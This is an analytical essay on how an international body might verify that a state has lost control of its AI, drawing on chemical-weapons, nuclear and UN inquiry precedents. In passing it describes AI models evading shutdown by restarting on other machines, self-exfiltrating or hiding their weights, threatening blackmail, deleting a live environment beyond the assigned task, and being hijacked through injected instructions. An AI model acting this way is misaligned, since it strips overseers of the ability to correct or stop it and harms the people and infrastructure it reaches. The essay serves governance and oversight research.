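# How an independent international body could verify that a state has lost control of its AI

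## What would have to be verified, and which bodies offer a model

Verifying a loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI) means establishing, on evidence that other governments can trust, whether the people in charge of an AI system can still direct it and stop it. The question becomes international when the system runs in one country and causes damage in others, and the governments disagree about what happened. No treaty deals with that situation, so planners have to borrow from fields in which outsiders already investigate matters that states would rather keep secret, such as chemical weapons, nuclear material and human rights.

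Suppose that over a few days, intruders break into hospital networks, banks and an electricity company in four countries. Security teams trace the traffic to data centres in a country called State X. X's government denies that anything is wrong. Its rivals announce that X's AI is out of control. Most other governments can't check either claim, but they have to decide quickly whether to help X, isolate it or threaten it.

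At least four accounts fit those facts. An AI system in X may be acting on its own. X's intelligence service may have ordered the intrusions. Criminals, or another state, may have rented or hijacked machines in X. Or an AI system may be doing roughly what a company in X told it to do, under careless instructions and with nobody watching. Establishing any one of these accounts requires evidence that rules out the others, its *rival explanations*, or makes them unlikely.

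Much depends on which one is true. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a crisis exercise at the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation. The players, who included current and former US officials, acted as the president's senior security advisers after a cyberattack of unknown origin had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. If China was behind it, they saw an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were behind it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI agent was behind it, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks. They knew they could not do all of this together. Four two-hour sessions modelled on US decision-making do not show how Beijing or Delhi would reason. The organisers also told the players at the start of the second turn that autonomous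 agents had carried out the attack. In the State X case, somebody would have to find that out, which is the hardest part.

### The basic terms

An *AI agent* is an AI model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that works towards a goal over many steps without a person approving each one. The model consists of *weights*, the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy of them can run it. A *transcript* is the record of an agent's reasoning, actions and results during one run. An investigator can use the weights to test what a model is capable of, but needs the transcript to learn what the agent did in a particular run.

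Even the weights are only part of the system. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) defines an AI system to also include certain prompts and the databases the model retrieves information from. An inspector who took only the weights from State X might run the model for weeks without reproducing the behaviour that caused the alarm.

*Loss of control* here means a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a UN-created group of 40 experts, used this wording in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), which announced its first thematic brief. The definition depends on what people can do, not on how much damage the system causes, so a destructive system that obeys X's generals is under control. Other definitions use different thresholds. The Institute for Security and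 Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, for example, requires that the operator has become unable to prevent, constrain or reverse unwanted outcomes.

*Attribution* means finding who or what caused an event, as distinct from finding that the event happened. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the global ban on those weapons, split the two tasks in Syria. Its Fact-Finding Mission determined whether anyone had used toxic chemicals as weapons, but its mandate, as the OPCW describes it, did not include identifying who had used them. Another team took on that task. In the State X case, nobody disputes that the intrusions happened. Attribution would settle whether an AI system in X carried them out, but not whether anyone in X could have stopped it, a question chemical weapons inspectors never face.

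A *fact-finding body* establishes and reports what happened but does not issue a binding judgment. Its *mandate* is the legal decision that creates the investigation and sets its questions, powers and duration. The *standard of proof* is how strong the evidence must be before the body states a finding. Most international fact-finding bodies use *reasonable grounds to believe*, which requires enough reliable, consistent information for a reasonable person to believe the fact. This standard is much lower than the one required for a criminal conviction.

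X's rivals may be unwilling to publish what they know. Governments accuse each other of cyberattacks, sometimes in groups, but Shany and Schmitt (2020) observe in *An International Attribution Mechanism for Hostile Cyber Operations* that governments seldom release the evidence, for fear of exposing their sources and methods. The United States and the United Kingdom hold that they have no legal duty to release it.

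After two Russian nationals were poisoned in Salisbury, England, in March 2018, the British government identified the nerve agent and then asked the OPCW to check the result, which it confirmed. In Shany and Schmitt's reading, Britain didn't need the laboratory work but wanted the credibility an outside body could add. Close allies will act on a government's word, as twenty of Britain's partners did when they moved to expel more than a hundred Russian diplomats before the OPCW had finished. But an accusation against State X would also have to convince countries that aren't closely allied with anyone, and some that are close allies of X.

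### Four models

The OPCW's attribution team, the Investigation and Identification Team, is the closest match to what the State X case needs. The treaty's member states decided to create it in June 2018, after the Security Council had failed to renew an earlier joint investigation by the OPCW and the UN. According to the OPCW's *Work of the Investigation and Identification Team* (2019), the Fact-Finding Mission had by then found use or likely use of chemical weapons in at least 39 incidents since April 2014, and the joint investigation had assigned responsibility for six. The new team started with nine others. Its evidence includes chemical markers, munition fragments and aircraft flight paths, all kept under a *chain of custody*, an unbroken record of who held each piece of evidence, to show that nobody altered it. In April 2020, the team reported reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian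 Air Force had used chemical weapons on at least three occasions (Anthony, *Strengthening Global Regimes*, 2020). An international body can therefore name a government as the culprit in a highly technical matter, but this team did so under a treaty that Syria had joined and that obliged Syria to cooperate.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses declarations, inspections and measurements, together called *safeguards*, to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Most of this work is routine and takes place without any accusation, but the agency can also carry out special inspections when a particular concern arises. States declare what they hold, so inspectors can identify a discrepancy if they find more or less than was declared. Inspectors would have no such baseline for State X's AI, because it has never given any international body a list of its large models or the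 data centres that run them.

UN commissions of inquiry are temporary. A political body, most often the Human Rights Council, creates one for a particular country or conflict and appoints its members. Shany and Schmitt count 31 such commissions, missions and similar bodies that the Council had set up by October 2019. The one for Syria, created in 2011, was told to establish the facts of alleged violations and, where possible, to identify those responsible. The idea goes back to the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, and an early commission, in 1904, could apportion blame between Britain and Russia for an incident in the North Sea. Commissions suit a crisis because a vote can create one without years of treaty-making. However, they rely heavily on witnesses, and there may be none to an incident in a data centre at night.

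Technical accident investigation, as in aviation, has a different purpose from the other three. Air crash investigators reconstruct a sequence of failures from wreckage and flight recorders to prevent another crash, and they leave blame to the courts. Qinghua Lu, a member of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has suggested that AI safety could adapt aviation's incident reporting and independent scrutiny. The approach is well suited to finding out which instruction, permission or missing safeguard let State X's system escape its operators' control. The nearest AI precedent is OpenAI's own inquiry, with outside investigators, into its models' break-in at the platform Hugging Face, which MLex's *OpenAI issues technical report on Hugging Face hack* (2026) covers. However, accident investigators depend on cooperation. The country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the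 inquiry, so under the same arrangement State X would be investigating itself after a failure inside its data centres.

### Why the AI question is harder

The OPCW's team looks for the individuals or entities behind an attack. In State X, the immediate actor may be a program that nobody told to enter a hospital network. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) profiles the AI system itself as the adversary, using a method that cybersecurity analysts normally apply to hacking groups. This may help with detection, but it helps less with responsibility, because under international law the operation must be attributed to a state. Shany and Schmitt give the two most likely grounds for attribution: an organ of the state launched the operation, or a private group did so on the state's instructions or under its effective control. An agent that nobody controls does not fit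 either ground well, but a state can also be responsible for an omission, which might include failing to switch off a system when it could have.

Investigators can separate three questions that *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) distinguishes: whose system carried out an operation, who deployed the system, and who commanded the deployment. A finding on one does not settle the others. In the paper's worked example on China, a US government advisory identifies the actor but no authorising commander, and no public record documents the chain of command, so the question of command stays open. The scheme has a gap in the case of State X, because it requires forensic evidence of a state's effective control over a system to show that the system belonged to that state, and X's control is in dispute.

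The body would also have to verify the state's conduct, because X may hide a loss of control out of embarrassment, fear of an attack, or hope of fixing the problem first. Concealment can last for years, as it did in Syria. Syria joined the chemical weapons ban in 2013 and declared a stockpile, which an international coalition set about destroying. In 2026 the OPCW and Syria's interim authorities uncovered chemical weapons that the Assad government had never declared, according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* (2026). The find came only after that government had fallen and its successors had begun to cooperate. Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026) reports that the OPCW recognised this change in July by restoring the country's voting rights.

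X may also falsely claim to have lost control. A government that has ordered a cyberattack could say that its AI acted on its own, a defence that would not be plausible for a chemical attack. The RAND exercises suggest what it would gain, since the players who suspected China were thinking about war and those who suspected a rogue agent were thinking about cooperation. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has warned that AI must not become "a convenient alibi to bypass accountability", as reported in Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He was talking about battlefield weapons, but the temptation is the same. An investigator therefore cannot accept a confession from X without checking it. X's rivals also have a motive to make false claims, since an AI emergency would be a convenient reason for sanctions or worse.

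Locating the machines that run an AI agent does not establish who directs it or whether copies are running elsewhere. A victim typically has a record of the agent's requests but cannot see the account that directs it, which *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) calls the attribution gap. The traffic from X's data centres could come from a foreign customer, or from one copy among several. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) cites research in which models showed some potential to copy their own weights to other machines and set up cloud servers. If the AI has copied itself to machines abroad, the intrusions would continue even if X shut down every server on its territory in front of inspectors. Nobody can count the copies of a file the way an inspector counts the shells in a chemical depot.

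All of this has to happen fast, because digital evidence can be gone within hours. The Syrian munitions could still be found years after the government had failed to declare them, but an operator can delete a rented server in minutes, and many systems automatically overwrite their old logs, so evidence can disappear even if nobody intends a cover-up. Bollinger and colleagues describe an incident in December 2025 in which a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business, assigned to fix a routine bug, deleted and rebuilt the live environment, causing a 13-hour outage. An agent that did the same in State X would destroy much of the evidence before any investigator set out. Private companies also hold many of the most revealing records, such as internal logs of what a model did, and Bollinger and colleagues expect outsiders to see even less as agents move from commercial clouds to their operators'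 own hardware.

### No body can investigate State X today

No existing body has the power to investigate whether a state has lost control of its AI. The OPCW's powers concern chemical weapons, and the IAEA's concern nuclear material. The UN's scientific panel on AI assesses evidence but has no inspectors. On 23 November 2026, Guterres urged governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks that includes independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

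Efforts to attribute cyberattacks, the closest parallel, give some reason to doubt that states will hurry to create such a body. The Atlantic Council, a think tank, proposed an international attribution body in 2014, followed by Microsoft in 2016 and RAND in 2017. Shany and Schmitt found that none of these proposals had gained much momentum by 2020. The states with the strongest cyber forces thought that such a body would duplicate what they could already do alone or with allies, and some preferred to keep the freedom that ambiguity gave them. Countries with less technical capacity were more open to the idea. Their counterparts in the State X case are the governments that cannot check for themselves what X and its rivals are telling them.

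## Stating the question: what counts as a state losing control of its AI

When X's rivals announce that its AI is out of control, they are making several claims at once, and some of these could be true while others are false. An investigating body could break the accusation into five statements and look for evidence on each:

- An identified AI system is carrying out the intrusions.
- No authorised person is directing them.
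- The people responsible for the system have tried to stop it and failed, or have no means of trying.
- The condition persists.
- It reaches beyond one firm to functions the state depends on, such as electricity, payments or military command.

To identify the system, investigators have to tie the intrusions to a particular model, running with particular tools under particular accounts. Sometimes no single system is to blame. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball et al., 2026) gives the example of the 2010 Flash Crash, in which automated trading programs reacted to one another and briefly wiped almost a trillion dollars off US markets. Fifteen years later, people still disagree about who caused it. If X's agents had triggered one another in the same way, investigators would have to treat the whole group as the system, and they would learn little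 from switching off one agent.

Every agent starts from somebody's instruction, so the question is whether anyone with authority over the system asked for these acts or approved them after they began. For example, an engineer who told an agent to look for weaknesses in the company's own network did not direct it to enter a hospital's network.

Investigators don't have to prove why the system acted. Many of the threat models that *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews involve an AI that seeks power or tries to preserve itself, but a malfunction could also leave operators unable to control a system. A system can also be *misaligned*, meaning it tends to behave in ways people did not intend, and still be easy to switch off. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science by international experts, mentions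 a chatbot that threatened to blackmail and hack a user. Nobody intended that output, but it isn't evidence that the developer couldn't shut the chatbot down.

The best evidence that a state tried and failed to stop an AI system is a dated shutdown command followed by records of the system continuing to run. It is harder to establish that the state was unable to stop it. A state might be able to stop the system only by cutting power to its own hospitals, and might decide not to. Whether that counts as losing control depends on how much harm stopping the system would have to cause before the mandate treats the state as unable to do it. The mandate's drafters should settle this before any inspectors are deployed.

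Persistence belongs on the list because a program that was out of control for only twenty minutes may have met every other condition during that time, and no government needs an international mission to investigate that. Persistence is also easy to misjudge. Gomez and colleagues distinguish containment, which means halting the harm, from restoring control, which means being able to direct, modify or shut down the system again. They expect responders to be able to judge containment within hours, but control only after days or weeks. If X cuts the power to a data centre, the intrusions stop, but nobody knows yet whether the agent will follow instructions when the power returns. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI that hides pieces of its weights on consumers' devices and reassembles itself once the authorities relax. Inspectors who arrive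 in a quiet week therefore can't conclude from the lack of activity that the problem is over.

### Whose control: the company's or the state's

A finding about one company could establish everything on the list except the last item, yet X's government might still be able to end the episode in an afternoon by sending police to the data centre. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue that control is always relative to who holds it and at what level, and that losing it at a lower level need not mean losing it higher up. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which requires, among other things, a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening.

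Applied to X, the loop suggests that a finding about the state would require investigators to learn whether ministers knew what was running in the country's data centres, whether they could agree on an order, and whether the order had any effect. Investigators would therefore need to test separately whether the company's engineers could stop the system and whether the authorities above them could. This applies even if the army runs the system, because a military unit can lose control of a system that the defence ministry can still disconnect.

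The functions at stake must also be X's own. Damage to hospitals in four other countries is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that X has lost anything at home.

Some state-level losses of control would not fit the list. Gruetzemacher describes a "slow capture", in which a country comes to depend on AI over many years until its people no longer have the skills or institutions to manage without it. Chin and colleagues go further, arguing that people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it, and that the potential for this has existed for a long time. They may well be right, but a body that sends out teams after incidents is poorly suited to investigating such a process, because it has no identifiable first day and no particular system to examine.

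### One event, several classifications

Suppose an agent belonging to a company in X breaks into the hospitals and banks. For four days the engineers' shutdown commands fail, because the agent keeps restarting on other machines in the same data centre. On the fifth day they cut the power, wipe the machines and regain control. The damage comes to $400 million, and nobody is hurt.

For those four days, humans could not reliably stop the system, so the event meets the definition that the UN's scientific panel uses. It also fits the wording of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which covers humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) quotes that wording but argues against reading it so broadly. Its scheme would class the event as a "Deviation", which falls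 short of loss of control.

The paper sets the threshold for loss of control at $1.4 billion of economic damage. That figure is adjusted for inflation from a 2011 US government risk assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion. The paper divides cases above the threshold into "Bounded" loss of control, which people can contain at great cost, and "Strict" loss of control, the most extreme category, which includes human extinction.

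The evidence for this threshold is thin. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 12 scenarios concrete enough to estimate their cost. The lowest estimate was about $30 billion, from which they inferred that "loss of control" does not cover small events. But these are scenarios that writers chose to imagine, and they tend to choose disasters. A threshold based on the US economy also makes little sense for a small country, where a $400 million loss might be a national emergency.

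Another problem is that the scheme uses the same damage estimate for both of its axes, severity and persistence. An agent that nobody could stop for a year but that did little harm would therefore score low on persistence, even though investigators would want to hear about it early. The paper itself says that loss of control may develop gradually and unnoticed, and that some small, contained cases may be warnings.

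Gruetzemacher starts from the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, which counts an event as a loss of control only if regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. Cutting the power to one building probably isn't extremely costly, so he would likely call the four-day event "sub-LOC", his term for a partial failure with a straightforward way to regain control. If the event did count as a loss of control, it would fall into Class 0, the lowest of three classes, which covers measures up to the shutdown of a single data centre. Class 1 events require wider restrictions on networks or computing, and Class 2 events require emergency shutdowns of critical infrastructure. He also separates "adversarial" cases, in which an AI intentionally undermines human control, from "accidental" ones, which arise from the way systems interact.

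These classes would help someone planning a response, but they are awkward for a fact-finder because they depend on which countermeasures an incident merits, which is a political judgement. The definition behind them has also changed. The previous edition of the safety report included the phrase "no clear path to regaining control", so the meaning of a mandate that cited only "the report's definition" could change from one year to the next.

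The eight criteria of Gomez and colleagues give the opposite result. They form a flowchart for deciding whether an incident needs an international response. The user first asks whether AI helped to cause the incident and whether the system is in scope; the authors exclude no field, not even the military. Three conditions then trigger escalation at once:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
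- the removal of a dangerous model's weights, without confirmed containment
- a developer that lacks "confirmed ability to intervene, correct, or shut down" its system

If none of these applies, the user considers whether the incident is part of a pattern, how severe the harm is, whether it is spreading across borders, whether it has irreversible effects abroad, and whether the incident was a near miss that other countries should know about.

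X's company would meet the third condition on the first day. It could also meet the condition by not responding to calls, because a missing confirmation is enough. That low threshold is sensible for an alarm, since a government that waits for proof of harm may wait too long, but it is far too low for a finding that control was lost. Confirmed harm in two countries would also have led to escalation even if the engineers had stopped the agent immediately. A decision to escalate could therefore justify sending a team to X, but the team could not use it as evidence that anyone had lost control.

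Existing laws depend more on injury and damage. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), California's frontier AI law counts loss of control as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury, although a separate clause covers models that deceive their developers in especially dangerous ways. The EU's AI Act also focuses mainly on harm that has already happened, such as serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. If one patient had died because a hospital's records were down, the event would count as a loss-of-control incident in California but remain a "Deviation" for Stix and colleagues.

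None of these schemes tests whether a government has lost control. They refer to the developer, "anyone", or humans in general. For State X, the mandate would be better if it required the facts themselves: how long the agent ran, who tried to stop it and how, and what it damaged. Each government could then apply the label its own law uses.

### Ruling out the other explanations

Each rival explanation would leave different traces.

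| Rival explanation | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would favour a real loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate state operation | Orders or target lists that match the intrusions; staff adjusting the agent as it works; stolen data reaching an agency of X | Officials' orders to stop, issued in private and at the time, which had no effect |
| Hijacked or stolen model | Logins by outsiders; instructions planted in material the agent read; copies running on strangers' accounts | Records of the agent choosing targets or making copies without any outside instruction |
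| Ordinary fault, already contained | A shutdown command that worked; no later activity; a supervised restart in which the system obeys | Activity that resumes after the shutdown, or that comes from machines the operator did not know about |
| Staged or invented incident | Logs that contradict those of victims and network companies; scripts written in advance; no sign of emergency measures inside X | Matching records from several independent holders; costly emergency measures that began before X said anything in public |

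Harm to X's own networks doesn't rule out a deliberate operation, because a planned attack can hurt the country that launched it. In 2017 the NotPetya malware, which the US and British governments attributed to the Russian military, spread around the world and hit the Russian oil company Rosneft.

AI agents are at serious risk of hijacking because they read so much outside text. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) cites tests in which attackers hid instructions in documents and code, and coding agents that read them ran malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts. The company in X would have lost control of a hijacked system, but the hijacker may have gained it. If so, the case would not meet the international safety report's definition, which requires the system to be outside anyone's control, and the victims would need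 to pursue the hijacker. Stolen weights raise the same difficulty, because investigators would have to find out whether a person or the model copied them.

Failing to watch an AI agent is different from being unable to stop it. If staff at a company in X gave their agent careless instructions on a Friday and went home, it might do a great deal of damage by Monday and then stop when first told to. That would be negligence rather than a loss of control. Cases near this boundary are hard to classify even when the company cooperates, and observers still dispute how to interpret the 2026 break-in by OpenAI's models.

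The explanations can also be true in sequence. X's intelligence service might launch the agent on Monday, order it to stop on Wednesday and find that it won't. The accusation of an attack and the claim of lost control would then both be true, but for different days. A finding therefore needs dates as well as a cause. It may also need different levels of confidence for different days. Gomez and colleagues offer a simple version of this, in which users mark AI's role in an incident as known, likely or unclear, and unclear cases stay open while they gather more evidence.

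### Technical control and legal control

So far, control has meant technical control, which people have if they can change what the system does or shut it down. This usually means that they hold the passwords, the weights or the power switch. Legal control is the authority to give orders to whoever holds those things.

Legal authority to stop an AI can exist without the technical ability to do so, and vice versa. A state's parliament may have empowered a ministry to shut down any AI model in the country, although no engineer there knows how to stop the one in question. Or the AI may be running in the cloud of a foreign company whose staff could stop it within minutes but don't take orders from the state. The government can then only ask the company for help, and investigators should check whether it did.

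Whether a state has an emergency law is thus poor evidence of whether it controls its AI. The United Nations panel reports that nobody has yet turned human oversight into a measurable requirement, so investigators have no technical threshold to apply either. A government that had recently shut down a large model in a drill would have a much better claim to control than one that had only legislated for a shutdown.

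### Can a state that has lost control still be responsible?

The standard statement of the law on state responsibility is a set of articles that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted in 2001. Courts and governments treat many of the articles as binding custom, although they are not a treaty. Under the articles, a state is responsible for an act or omission that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations.

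Under Article 7, the conduct of a state's organs, such as its army or intelligence service, is attributable to the state even if they exceed their authority or disobey instructions, provided they act in an official capacity. The drafters had disobedient officers in mind, and no international court has ruled on a disobedient AI. But if X's army deployed the agent, the most natural reading is that the agent is the army's equipment and that deploying it is the army's conduct. On that reading, the conduct would be attributable to X even if X proved that the agent had ignored its orders. X might still have breached fewer rules than a deliberate attacker, since some obligations depend on what the state intended.

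For private companies, the main test is in Article 8, which covers people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. "Control" here means a government's control over the people working for it, not anyone's ability to stop a machine. The International Court of Justice applied a strict test in 1986. The United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels in Nicaragua, but the Court did not attribute their abuses to it because the evidence did not show that it had effective control of the operations in question. By that standard, intrusions by a company's agent would not be X's own acts if X had only given the company subsidies and chips, but they would be if X had told the company to carry them out. A state can also adopt conduct afterwards, as Iran did after militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979. X might do so if its leaders praised the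 intrusions and chose to let them continue.

If the agent belongs to a private company that acted alone, X may still have broken a duty of *due diligence*, the duty to take reasonable steps against harm to other states from its territory. The classic case is Corfu Channel. In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. The Court never established who laid them, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about the minefield and had given no warning. Similarly, investigators might be able to show that X's government knew what the agent was doing and gave no warning, even if they never work out why the agent did it.

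In Bosnia's case against Serbia, in 2007, the Court held that a state with a duty to prevent genocide must use the means within its power, and can't excuse itself by proving that they would have failed. The Court limited this reasoning to genocide, but if it applied to AI, X would have to try even if a shutdown looked hopeless. Governments disagree about whether due diligence binds them in cyberspace. France and the Netherlands say it does, while Britain has said there is not yet enough state practice to establish such a rule. In 2015, a group of government experts at the UN listed a similar commitment as a voluntary norm.

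X's best defence would be *force majeure*, which excuses a state when an irresistible force or unforeseen event beyond its control makes it materially impossible to perform its obligation. A real loss of control seems to qualify, unless the state's own conduct brought it about or the state had accepted the risk. If a state's army released a poorly tested agent, the first exception would apply, and perhaps the second. X would also struggle to argue that the event was unforeseen, because a UN panel warned in July 2026 that the risk of losing control of agents was growing.

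A state that has lost control can therefore be responsible, and often will be. If a private company's agent escapes on Monday, and X learns of it on Tuesday, orders a shutdown, warns the victims and asks for help, X has probably breached nothing, even if the agent runs for another month. If X denies everything for a week, it may be responsible for its silence and inaction, at least according to governments that accept the duty. If the agent belonged to X's intelligence service, X is responsible for it from Monday. The agent's behaviour could be identical in all three cases, so investigators need the ministry's emails and phone records as much as the agent's transcripts.

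## Deciding who can order an investigation and who acts on the result

Investigators can't ask a ministry for its emails until a body with the authority to order an investigation has done so, and the government under suspicion usually has allies in that body. Governments argued for years over who should identify those who had used chemical weapons in Syria.

### How the Security Council created an investigation and lost it

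A Security Council resolution needs nine of 15 votes, and any of the five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) can veto it. On 7 August 2015, after negotiations mostly between the United States and Russia, the Council voted unanimously to create the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism. The Mechanism investigated only cases in which the OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission had already found that a chemical attack had happened or probably had. According to al-bab's *To Blame or Not to Blame?*, the Mechanism could name those responsible but had no power to act against them, and its mandate ran for a year at a time.

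Russia turned against the Mechanism once it began to blame Russia's ally, the Syrian government, for attacks. The *January 2018 Monthly Forecast* (2017) from Security Council Report, an organisation that follows the Council's work, describes the dispute. The Mechanism eventually blamed the Syrian government for four attacks and Islamic State for two. From 2016, Russia called its conclusions unsubstantiated and argued that they couldn't be final until Syria had carried out its own investigations. The Council renewed the mandate in November 2016, but the talks took so long that the Mechanism couldn't plan or hire staff, which disrupted its work for several months.

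In 2017 Russia vetoed five draft resolutions on chemical weapons in Syria. One, which China also vetoed, would have imposed sanctions on perpetrators the Mechanism had identified. Three others would have extended the Mechanism's mandate.

The United States called a vote on renewing the Mechanism's mandate on 24 October, two days before the Mechanism was due to report on a sarin attack at Khan Shaykhun, so that the renewal would not depend on the findings. Russia vetoed the renewal, although it said the Mechanism should continue, and then rejected the report. It complained that the investigators had not visited the site, had neglected the chain of custody and had relied on doubtful sources. On 16 November the Council voted on rival American and Russian drafts. Russia vetoed the American draft, and only four members supported the Russian one. The next day Japan proposed a one-month extension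 while the Secretary-General worked out changes to the Mechanism's methods. Twelve members voted in favour, but Russia vetoed the extension and the mandate expired.

The lack of a site visit was a weakness, but better fieldwork probably would not have saved the Mechanism. Russia had blocked its renewal before the report came out, and then rejected an extension meant to address Russia's own complaints about method.

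The Mechanism ended largely because its mandate had an expiry date. The Council had to renew the mandate every year, so Russia could wait to see whom the investigators named and then veto the renewal. If the mandate had had no end date, closing the Mechanism would have taken a new resolution, which the United States, Britain or France could have vetoed. Russia might never have agreed to that in 2015, but anyone drafting a mandate for State X should still try to let it run until the final report.

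### The OPCW's member states take over

After a reported chemical attack on the town of Douma in April 2018, the United States proposed a new attribution body, and Russia vetoed that as well. Britain, the United States and nine other countries then took the question to the OPCW. Every member state has a vote in its Conference of the States Parties, and none has a veto. On 27 June 2018 the Conference adopted a British draft by 82 votes to 24, more than the two-thirds majority the treaty requires. It instructed the OPCW's staff, the Technical Secretariat, to identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. Anthony lists China, India, Iran, Russia, South Africa and Syria among the 24 opponents.

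Russia argued that the Conference had exceeded its mandate and that states would have to amend the treaty to create such a team. Syria refused to recognise the team or help it. Boris Johnson, then British foreign secretary, had already argued on the supporters' side, in a speech to the Conference that Shany and Schmitt quote, that attribution was "clearly part of the OPCW's technical remit" and required no change to the treaty.

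The treaty's text gives that answer some support. Under one of its annexes, inspectors who investigate an alleged attack must report anything they find that might identify the origin of the weapons. The 2018 decision has similar wording in its request for information "potentially relevant to the origin" of the weapons used in Syria. But reporting such information is not quite the same as setting out to identify the culprit, so Russia's objection wasn't frivolous. Supporters could also argue that an amendment would take too long. Anthony points out that it would have been a long process, if states could have agreed on one at all.

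India also objected that states had had only about four weeks to consider the idea and that the OPCW normally decided by consensus. It thought the decision would give the Director-General, "as an individual, unprecedented and unchecked powers". The attribution team addressed the concern about unchecked powers in its first report, explaining that it was not a court and could not make final findings that a state had broken the treaty. The concern about consensus proved partly right, since the team's funding became a source of conflict in the OPCW's budget talks.

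Attribution also made access harder to get. Fact-finding in Syria had rested on an agreement between the Director-General and the Syrian government. A South African official told Anthony that no such agreement was possible once a mission might name culprits. State X would probably take the same view. It might admit experts who only wanted to know what its system had done, but refuse a team that also asked which ministers had known about it.

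The 2018 decision also lets any member state that is investigating a possible chemical attack on its own territory ask the Director-General for experts to help identify the perpetrators. A similar rule for AI would let the four countries in the State X case invite investigators into their own hospitals and banks without X's consent.

But a state attacked on its own soil doesn't always want the culprit named publicly. In 2017 assassins used the nerve agent VX to kill Kim Jong Nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at Kuala Lumpur airport. *The International Legal Framework for Management of the Chemical Weapons Prohibition* (Serbin, 2025) reports that Malaysia asked the OPCW for technical help but kept the investigation largely to itself and avoided linking the attack to North Korea.

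### Who can start an investigation, and who can block it

Other international bodies can order investigations too, under very different rules.

| Route | Who can start it | Who can block it | Could it cover State X's AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Security Council | Nine of 15 members, with no veto | Any one permanent member | Yes, if the situation might endanger international peace |
| OPCW Conference | Two-thirds of the states voting | Just over a third of the states voting | No, chemical weapons only |
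| OPCW challenge inspection | Any one member state | Three-quarters of the 41-member Executive Council, within 12 hours | No, chemical weapons only |
| UN Secretary-General's mechanism | The Secretary-General, after a report from any UN member | No vote can stop it, but the state concerned can refuse entry | No, chemical and biological weapons only |
| Human Rights Council | A majority of those voting among its 47 members | A majority against; the state concerned can refuse entry | Partly, where people's rights are at stake |
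| UN General Assembly | Two-thirds of the states voting, on questions of peace and security | Just over a third of the states voting; the state concerned can refuse entry | Yes, but it cannot compel cooperation |
| IAEA special inspection | The agency, with its 35-member Board able to demand access | A majority of the Board, or the state concerned by refusing entry | No, nuclear safeguards only |

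The Security Council has the strongest powers on this list, but the United States and China, where most of the leading AI companies are based, both have a veto. The Council would therefore be least able to act in the cases most likely to arise. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from certain votes, but Council members have seldom followed that rule.

A power that one official can use without a vote is harder to block. The UN Secretary-General's mechanism for investigating chemical attacks is one such power, and it rests on a 1987 General Assembly resolution. The Secretary-General used it in 2013 in Syria, which had not yet joined the chemical weapons treaty, and the OPCW lent its expertise. The team had the authority to establish whether anyone had used chemical weapons, but not to establish who had used them. The General Assembly could adopt a similar resolution on AI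 now, while no government knows whether it will be State X. Investigators would still need State X to let them in, and a Secretary-General who hopes for a second term might hesitate to use the power against a permanent member of the Security Council.

The General Assembly can also create an investigation. In December 2016 it voted by 105 to 15, with 52 abstentions, to set up a body that gathers evidence of serious crimes in Syria for future trials. Russia could vote against this but not veto it. The body spent years collecting evidence from outside Syria.

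The Human Rights Council could create a commission quickly, but a human rights mandate would be an awkward fit for investigating a loss of control of AI. The commission could ask whether X's government had failed to protect hospital patients, but it would have less reason to examine an intrusion at a bank.

To get inspectors in quickly, planners might copy the OPCW's challenge inspection. One member state can demand an inspection of a site in another, and the inspectors go unless a large majority of the Executive Council votes within half a day to stop them. Under that rule, X's allies would need 31 votes to block an inspection. However, no state used this procedure against Syria, so there is little evidence of how it would work against a government determined to resist.

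### The UN's AI panel can assess but not inspect

According to Oweke's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, the job of the UN's scientific panel on AI is to synthesise existing research in annual reports. Between reports it can issue thematic briefs, which go through less scientific scrutiny, and it used one to discuss the 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents. If a crisis broke out over State X, the panel could tell governments whether a model like X's could plausibly copy itself to other machines, but it could not demand the logs that would show whether X's model had done so.

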